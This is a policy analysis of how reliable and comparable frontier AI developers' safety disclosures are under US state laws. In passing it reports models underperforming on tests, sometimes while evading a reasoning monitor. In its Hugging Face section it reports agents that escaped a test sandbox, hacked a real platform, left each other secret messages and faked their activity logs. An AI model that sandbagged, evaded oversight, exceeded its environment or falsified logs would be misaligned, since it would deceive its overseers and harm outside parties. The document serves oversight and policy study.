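A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model is trying. If models increasingly recognize tests and act differently in them, scores from successive years will no longer measure the same thing, even if the questions stay the same.

In an automated audit of behavior, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts with signs of this, which was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A model that thinks it is in a test could behave better, try harder or hold back. The transcripts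 come from audits of behavior, not cyber tests, so the percentages don't carry over to cyber scores.

OpenAI has tested whether it would notice a model deliberately underperforming. When it instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

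Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result shows that it can underperform, not that it tends to. There is some evidence that models underperform without being told to. The evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

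Even a moderate change in how often models hold back on tests could hide real progress. Suppose that two successive models would score 50% and 60% if they never held back, and that each scores half as much when it holds back. If the first holds back in 10% of runs and the second in 40%, their published scores will be 47.5% and 48%. Readers would see a gain of half a point and could not tell from the scores that the real gain was ten points.

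The bias could be in the opposite direction in another series, so a forecaster can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. It would help if every card reported how often the model recognized that each capability test was a test, and how its scores differed when it did. Google's contents page for Gemini 4 Argon lists a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in the chapter on biological and chemical weapons. It lists no such section in the chapter on cyberattack, although Google may cover the subject elsewhere in that chapter.

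### How outsiders have graded the reports

Stelling and colleagues graded developers' frameworks, which contain plans. The available work grading reports on actual models is small in scale. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared one model from each of seven developers. For each type of risk, it recorded the level of detail, the tests, whether the results were numerical, and whether the developer gave human or AI baselines.

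Developers differed widely in how much they reported on biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, with baselines for people and other models. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave numerical results and moderate detail. DeepSeek had published nothing about these risks for its R1 model.

A second edition followed in November. For cyberattacks, the Future of Life Institute separated the scope of a developer's tests from the details of its method, such as the tools it gave the model. This is useful because two developers can cover the same scope with methods whose results can't be compared. One developer's entry lists eight challenges for four skills, including reconnaissance and tool development.

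Both editions came out before SB 53 took effect, and with one model per company, they can't show whether a developer's reporting was improving. They also grade how fully a company reports, not how comparable its reports are, so two companies could both get top marks for detailed reports on different tests.

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But the industry has not agreed on a scale for measuring these threats, and the forum acknowledges in the same report that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging.

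### The best case for comparison

The strongest series come from evaluators who give the same test to several models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this with simulated networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open for attackers.

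AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. These results are much better evidence of progress between Sol and Astra than a change in OpenAI's own assessment, because AISI gave all three models the same test and has no product to sell.

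The change from no successes to all successes still shows only that the range's difficulty lies between the two models' abilities, not how far apart those abilities are. The result also doesn't distinguish Astra from its successor. So far it covers only one developer, although AISI expects to test models from others. If it tests them under the same conditions, Zero Energy could provide the direct comparison between developers that the companies' cards don't.

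Outside evaluators can also change their test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The paper examines a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Forecasters should treat results from before and after the change in internet access as separate series unless AISI reruns an older model.

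Anthropic's cards also show that a developer can keep using a set of tests across models, at least for a while. In July, Anthropic reported five cyber tests for Opus 5, two of them new. In September, it used at least four of the five again for Mythos 5.1 and compared the two models on them. Its summaries also let a reader rank four of its models on overall cyber ability. Opus 4.8 is the weakest, followed by Opus 5 and then Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 is at least level with Mythos 5. Because Opus 5 came out after the stronger Mythos 5, a chart of every release would show an apparent decline. To track the frontier, a forecaster should plot the best result achieved by each date.

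Tests can also spread from one company to another. In February, Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which involves planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of it. Anthropic added the benchmark to its test set in July. Because a leading model scored zero on it, the benchmark could measure improvement for longer than one on which scores start at 80%.

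Independent analysts can learn more by pooling sources. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview for Epoch AI. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks from known flaws. Its effect on finding new flaws was unclear because spending on the search had jumped along with the number of reported flaws, so the increase could have come from a better model or a bigger budget.

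Ho's analysis is close to what a forecaster wants because it uses results from several developers to estimate a lead in months. It relied on benchmarks that more than one company had used and on public results from outside the system cards. A forecaster with only the required summaries would have had neither of these.

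## How far can a reader trust the filings?

Even comparable figures can be wrong, and neither law requires an official to check them. Readers mostly have to rely on a developer's fear that the state attorney general, an employee or an outside group will catch a false statement. In SB 53's first year, an outside group identified possible broken promises by comparing public documents, but outsiders had far fewer chances to check the figures.

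### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act has similar bans. A mistyped score would rarely be material, but hiding the fact that a model had crossed a risk threshold almost certainly would be.

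California's bans on false statements exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer tests a model competently and reports that the model can't help a novice build a biological weapon, but an outside laboratory later shows that it can. The report was wrong, but the developer probably broke no rule. If the developer's own tests had shown the danger and it had left them out of the report, the exception wouldn't protect it. Readers therefore get more protection from lies than from mistakes, which may well be more common while testing methods are so new.

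Many figures in a system card, such as a mathematics score or the cost of training, also fall outside the bans because they have no obvious connection with catastrophic risk. A developer that exaggerated one of these figures would instead risk violating general consumer-protection law.

Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still be liable for not following it.

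California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the consulting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's penalties apply to large frontier developers, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, so the state can't use them against a smaller company that publishes a misleading report.

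A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and far less time for the largest developers. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, and companies probably worry more about bad publicity and further regulation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. Within a week, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) covered the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

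The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required the safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card published with the model.

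OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It had said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

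OpenAI's reading is plausible as safety policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances for sabotage. But the company explained the rule in the same document that announced the result, when it already knew which reading would allow the release. A reader who recorded the rule in January could not have known that it depended on autonomy. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by first publishing a revised framework with a justification, which SB 53 allows at any time.

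California has never publicly resolved the complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September, after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from 1 to 3 for each of four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

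By 14 September, OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and described the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. On that view, the tiers may not require separately published results. But the Midas Project has the stronger argument on loss of control, because SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments a developer carries out under its framework.

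Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. Keeping them private would make its transparency report incomplete, while never assigning them may have broken its framework. Either way, forecasters lost a potentially useful series of up to twelve ordered ratings from three releases.

The possible penalty is just as unclear, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum for these three releases would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately.

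### A lawsuit under older laws

As of 6 December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a penalty from any company under SB 53 itself. He did sue OpenAI on 16 November over a cyberattack in July, in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar kinds of misconduct. Unfair-competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support such a case. The state seeks $2,500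 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Older laws have the advantage of being broad. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that SB 53's incident-reporting rules don't clearly cover incidents that cause no deaths or serious damage. Wilf-Townsend, a legal scholar MLex interviewed, thought it made sense for states to investigate under more flexible laws but warned against treating them as a substitute for updated AI rules.

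Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, a dataset built from OpenAI's public statements would include about a third of the incidents. The undisclosed incidents alone don't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, which doesn't require developers to publish a list of them.

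No court has yet tested the state's claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

Bonta's office used its legal powers to obtain a total that outsiders didn't have. But it alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

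### Who could catch a false figure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to start with a media report, a whistleblower's tip or the attorney general's own suspicion, so ARI expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. ARI calls the law a good first step but an inadequate model for a federal standard.

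The Carnegie Endowment's report, *Trust but Verify*, is more favorable, describing SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. But ARI is right about routine verification, because the power to investigate doesn't oblige those bodies to check every filing. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs stronger means of evaluation.

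Existing checks still provide some protection against false filings. A developer that lies risks a lawsuit. Developers must also keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years, so investigators can compare them with the published text. Public scrutiny takes few resources, and the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers using only public documents.

Whistleblowers could reveal things that no document shows. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and lets them sue to stop retaliation. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models and notices that a published score is wrong may not be covered if assessing risk isn't part of the job. KPMG's comparison lists whistleblower protections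 in California's law but none in New York's.

How likely someone is to catch a false statement depends on what it is about:

| Statement in a filing | Who could notice that it was false |
|---|---|
| Release date | Anyone |
| Score on a public benchmark | Outsiders who can run the released model, unless the developer tested a version without safeguards |
| Score on a private test | Employees and any outside evaluator with access |
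| "The model did not reach our threshold" | Employees; outsiders only if the threshold is clear and they can test for it |
| "We followed our framework" | Employees; outsiders only where the framework calls for visible actions |

The private scores and threshold verdicts that forecasters most want are hard for outsiders to check. An outside evaluator's result is good supporting evidence, especially if the developer could not choose whether to publish it. Without such a result, a forecaster can reasonably treat a specific score as honest, since faking it would involve several employees and create legal risk. A threshold verdict depends more on the developer's judgment, so it is safer to allow more room for error in it.

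### Does liability reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 50% on a named test until two outside teams have tried to break its safeguards, and another promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" to "high-risk" models. Both promises can satisfy SB 53, but only the first is specific enough for an outsider to easily show that the company broke it. The second is almost useless as data, but a lawyer who wanted to reduce the company's legal risk would choose it.

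ARI argues that SB 53 allows a company to publish a framework that amounts to doing essentially nothing, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

Nobody seems to have measured whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer, and the available evidence is mixed. In June 2026, six months after the law took effect, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general promise. OpenAI's defense against a complaint in February also relied on wording that it called ambiguous, so unclear drafting has already been useful to one company.

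On the other hand, frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before anyone could enforce them. Google removed the doubling figure from its AI research threshold a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute has since found several frameworks more complete than before, and OpenAI chose to include three tiers in a document it wrote partly for the California law.

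Liability probably does give companies an incentive to write vaguely, but its effect so far looks modest. OpenAI's next revision will be a good test, because its promise to assign tiers was specific enough for the Midas Project to use against the company. If OpenAI removes the promise without an equally clear replacement, that would be some evidence that liability discourages precision. From January, New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" should push companies to be more precise.

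Liability may also affect how companies rate individual models. A company worried about making misleading statements may write "We can't rule out that the model reached the threshold" instead of giving a firm estimate, because that statement is hard to prove false. But a cautious rating can also create duties. The February complaint was possible only because OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" as a precaution. Another company might therefore wait for stronger evidence before assigning a higher rating, which would delay its recorded threshold crossings.

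### What audits may add

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring independent audits. No other US jurisdiction had such a requirement, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), which describes the Illinois law as adding an "audit layer" to the other two.

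California followed with two laws about the auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

| Law | Main dates | What it covers | Public result |
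|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Whether a large developer complies with the law's framework requirements | A summary of the findings and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Criteria for designating verification organizations | No published audit of frontier developers required |
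| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Who may carry out audits of the controls and processes needed to comply with state law | A registry of auditors, not their findings |

A company that first becomes a large frontier developer shortly before 2028 or later has 90 days before the Illinois duty begins. The first audit summaries will therefore probably appear during 2028, depending on how long the audits take. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The auditors' working papers are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

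An Illinois auditor could settle some questions that outsiders can't. If OpenAI still promised in 2028 to assign risk tiers, the auditor could check whether internal records of those tiers existed and report the result. But the auditor would not necessarily rerun any tests. In the invented series of task lengths, an audit might confirm that the developer ran its promised evaluation in October, but not that the 16-hour result was correct.

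California's two AI auditing laws add less assurance for now, because they govern who can do audits while SB 53 still doesn't require a frontier developer to commission one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international auditing standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. Calvin told Mission Local that California could have started setting up mandatory audits earlier if SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had become law.

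Audits could also strengthen the incentive to be vague, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find fewer failures if the framework makes fewer clear promises. The Illinois law requires each developer to hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the client. California's registry might reduce that problem if registration came with strict independence rules, but the state doesn't have to open it until a year after the Illinois audits begin.

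## What do regulators receive that the public does not?

State regulators receive two kinds of confidential filing. Large frontier developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models inside the company, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Both go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) in California and, from January 2027, will go to the DFS office in New York. Officials should therefore hear about some unreleased models and some accidents before the public does. But neither law requires developers to include training compute or test scores in these filings, so even the full set might not be enough to plot a trend.

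### Summaries of risk from internal use

In California, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but under the text in AGORA, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to tell OES in writing. In New York, a developer needs the DFS office's agreement to use a different schedule, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

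The longer a developer waits to release a model it is using internally, the more warning OES gets from the summaries. Suppose a developer starts using a new model at a random point in the quarter, assesses it immediately and releases it two months later. A quarterly summary would reach OES before the release about two-thirds of the time, by an average of one month in those cases. If the developer waited six months to release the model, the summary would always come first, by an average of four and a half months. Reporting twice a year would cut that average to three months.

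Officials may mostly gain earlier notice, because neither law specifies what a summary must contain. A summary doesn't have to name the model, describe the tests or compare the results with the previous quarter's. A developer could arguably comply by writing, "We assessed our internal models for cyberattack and loss of control and judged the risk acceptable." Companies may even publish more about what some unreleased models can do than they tell OES in their summaries. Anthropic and OpenAI recently published charts showing the capabilities of four such models, and SB 53 doesn't oblige either company to give OES those figures.

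The duty also covers only assessments that developers carry out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a law requires reporting on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, which must cover internal use. A company that promised quarterly assessments could not quietly stop doing them, but one that promised to assess its models "as appropriate" would have much more freedom.

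Outsiders don't know how many summaries OES has received. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who heads OES's homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the state's cybersecurity center had opened a secure portal for the filings. He said the summaries would help the center identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal. Snow gave no number and turned to the state's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

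Six companies appear to have written or revised frameworks for SB 53. If all of them had kept to the default schedule, OES would have held about a dozen summaries by then. Bauer-Kahan was not confident that it had that many. Mission Local reported that she said at the same hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue limit, must report incidents. In California, the developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. In New York, it must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

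An invented case for each of the four kinds of incident shows how much the definitions leave out:

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | An invented case that would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, including changes or theft | Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result | A foreign government steals the weights, but nobody gets hurt |
| A catastrophic risk that comes to pass | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion | A model carries out a cyberattack by itself and causes $200 million in damage |
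| Loss of control of a model | Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result | Agents escape a test and damage only computer systems |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows materially greater catastrophic risk | A model hides a shortcut it took on a routine coding task |

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion, because both laws exclude lost equity value from property damage. Some of the harm conditions were added late. An analysis published by the California Legislature lists amendments that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

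As a result, regulators will usually learn of an incident through this channel only if it was serious enough to reach the news anyway. The exception is deceptive behavior by a model. Reports of it are also the most useful for forecasting, since a record of models evading their developers' monitoring could show a problem growing before it hurt anyone. But developers can report only the deception they notice, and noticing it gets harder as models get better at it. A fall in the number of reports could therefore mean that models had become either more honest or better at hiding their deception.

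An incident report is short. On the reporting form, the agency must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Neither law requires the agency to ask which model was involved, how capable it was, or how long the incident went on before anyone noticed, though an agency could add such questions. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

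Members of the public can report incidents too. Both agencies must review the reports they get from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public. California also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. If many did, the reports would cover some of the efficiently trained models that the public filings can miss.

### Who may see the filings

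Both states exempt the summaries and the incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or researcher can't obtain them by request. The agencies can share some of them within government, and here the two laws differ:

| Filing | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | OES staff with a specific need to know; the sharing clause doesn't mention summaries | Authorized staff of the DFS office, and other government bodies at the office's discretion |
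| Incident report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other government bodies at the office's discretion |
| Report from a protected employee | The same recipients as for an incident report | No equivalent in the act |

New York's office must also consider sending both kinds of filing to the state attorney general. The filings stay exempt from the state's public-records law after the office passes them on. In California, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they share a report. Even lawmakers may therefore receive redacted copies, as CalMatters (2025) noted shortly before the law took effect.

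SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid OES to share the summaries, but doing so would be legally risky. The law's list of what officials may share omits the summaries, and the law separately limits access to people who need to know. The Department of Technology may therefore be unable to read them for its yearly review of the law's definitions, even though they are the state's main source of information about unreleased models.

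Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing. They think assessments of internal use and unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility. A state agency may lack both the staff and the authority to act on these assessments.

The California legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details while a company is still fixing a weakness, but a much weaker one for withholding a two-year-old summary of a model the company has since released or retired. Neither exemption has an end date, so forecasters can't count on being able to build a data series from old filings later.

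### The Hugging Face case

The first big test of the law's incident reporting came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and put the models in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, though no person had told them to. OpenAI traced the attack to its own products only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).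 The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, not the laws on frontier models.

Snow told the August hearing that the incident had not met SB 53's threshold for a report. It clearly fell outside the three kinds of reportable incident that require harm, since there was no known injury and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. It is much less clear whether the incident counted as deception.

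SB 53 requires a developer to report deceptive behavior only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met this condition, because nobody had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

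They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. In July, the public evidence was also consistent with models using every available means to finish a task, without trying to hide it. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to Mission Local's account of it, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on is close to what people ordinarily mean by deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring, so the case for deception is stronger now than when Snow testified.

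The remaining condition is that the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of an event that kills more than 50 people. One could reasonably argue that the condition was met, since the law's list of catastrophic dangers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. But a model can do something on that list without making a disaster of the required size materially more likely, and the law provides no guidance on how to tell when it does.

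OES has given only a brief public explanation. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's Government Operations Agency has also recommended wider incident reporting.

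A developer's duty to report depends on whether a model was being deceptive or had become materially more dangerous, but the developer may need a long investigation to find out. Arnold and Llerena also raise this problem. The law was supposed to get this same information to the government.

### What voluntary disclosure added

OpenAI voluntarily told the public more about the July attack than the law would have required it to tell OES in confidence. The METR and Redwood investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A statutory report could have left out both numbers. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that the companies' own disclosures would probably be more helpful to the state than anything it received under SB 53.

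Voluntary disclosure has gaps too, because the company decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

Other companies then looked for similar cases. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs because of the OpenAI incident. It found three cases in which models had entered the systems of real organizations. Each time, somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Meta disclosed an incident too. Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of these incidents from voluntary public disclosures.

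Public disclosures of incidents rose sharply in the summer of 2026, partly because companies searched their records. Anthropic's three cases amount to one for every 47,000 logs, and a company can easily miss events that rare unless it looks for them. The rate would be useful trend data if Anthropic repeated the review each year with the same method, but neither state requires that. A company's lack of disclosures is even harder to interpret because, as KQED pointed out in July, it doesn't mean that nothing happened.

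### The yearly incident reports

The public should eventually get some statistics from the confidential reports. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. New York's first such report is due a year later. California's attorney general must produce a similar yearly report on disclosures by protected employees, also starting in 2027.

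As of 6 December 2026, OES doesn't appear to have produced its first report. In August, California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates for every year to 2038 but no filed report. SB 53 requires OES to send the report to the legislature and the governor but doesn't expressly require OES to publish it. The public will probably be able to read it, however, because the register has a column for web links.

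The first report could easily show no incidents. OES decided that the best-known case of the year didn't qualify, and Snow named no case that did. Yet in November the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Forecasters could not treat a zero in the official report as evidence that such events were rare, because it would reflect the legal definition of an incident.

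Details of the counting will also affect the series:

- OES reports on incidents it has reviewed since its last report. It might review an incident from December 2026 in January and include it a year later, so the totals may not match calendar years.
- A developer may have to report one incident to both states. If each state reports two incidents, the true total could be anything from two to four, and anonymized reports may not let readers work out which.
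- Both agencies must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few covered companies, even the type and month of an incident could identify one, so the reports may contain little beyond a total.
- Both agencies can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if one exists. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't require one. California's count could then fall because companies had started reporting elsewhere.

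New York's report may be more informative because it must also include anything the DFS office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law that the office recommends. The office could therefore publish, for example, how many internal-use summaries it had received. California must first settle how to handle incidents. In August, Snow said that the state was still writing its procedures for responding to them. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* listed how to triage incident information as one of the choices the state faced.

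### How little a small count can show

Even perfect counts would say little about a trend if there were only a few incidents a year. Suppose that incidents occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of a year with none is

*P*(0) = e^(−*λ*).

If incidents happened at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year with none would be about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a year without incidents therefore rules out only rates above about three a year. A zero in California's first report would be consistent with incidents almost never happening or with one happening every four months on average. Three yearly reports of zero in a row would lower the limit to about one a year, but by then the models would be very different.

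A rise is also hard to detect. If OES reported two incidents in one year and four in the next, a headline could truthfully say that incidents had doubled. But suppose that the underlying rate had not changed. Each of the six incidents would then be equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance of four or more falling in the second year would be

(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 ≈ 34%.

If nothing had changed, a rise at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. After a year with two incidents, the next year would need at least nine for that chance to fall below 5%.

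Real incidents will probably be less independent than this calculation assumes. One faulty test environment or one model with a recurring fault can cause several incidents in a week, and such clusters make the yearly totals vary more. The totals also depend on how many agents a company runs. If it runs ten times as many as the year before and has twice as many incidents, incidents per agent have fallen, but neither law requires companies to report how many agents they run.

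The incident counts will be more useful for detecting large changes. If California reported no incidents for 2026 and twenty for 2027, under the same definition, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Descriptions of incidents would also help, because one well-documented case of a model deceiving its developer would be important evidence even if the rate of such cases were unknown.

### What the EU can obtain

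The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can obtain some of the figures that the state laws leave out. A company that offers such a model in the EU generally has to keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request. Annex XI of the act requires this documentation to include the training time and the computing resources used in training, such as the number of operations. For models that pose systemic risk, the documentation must also include evaluation results.

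A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore keep a dated list of large training runs. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a detailed report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. If documents aren't enough, the office can seek access to the model to evaluate it.

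The EU rules also cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The harms include disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights, which can be serious without killing 50 people. A record of incidents under the EU rules should therefore have fewer years with no entries.

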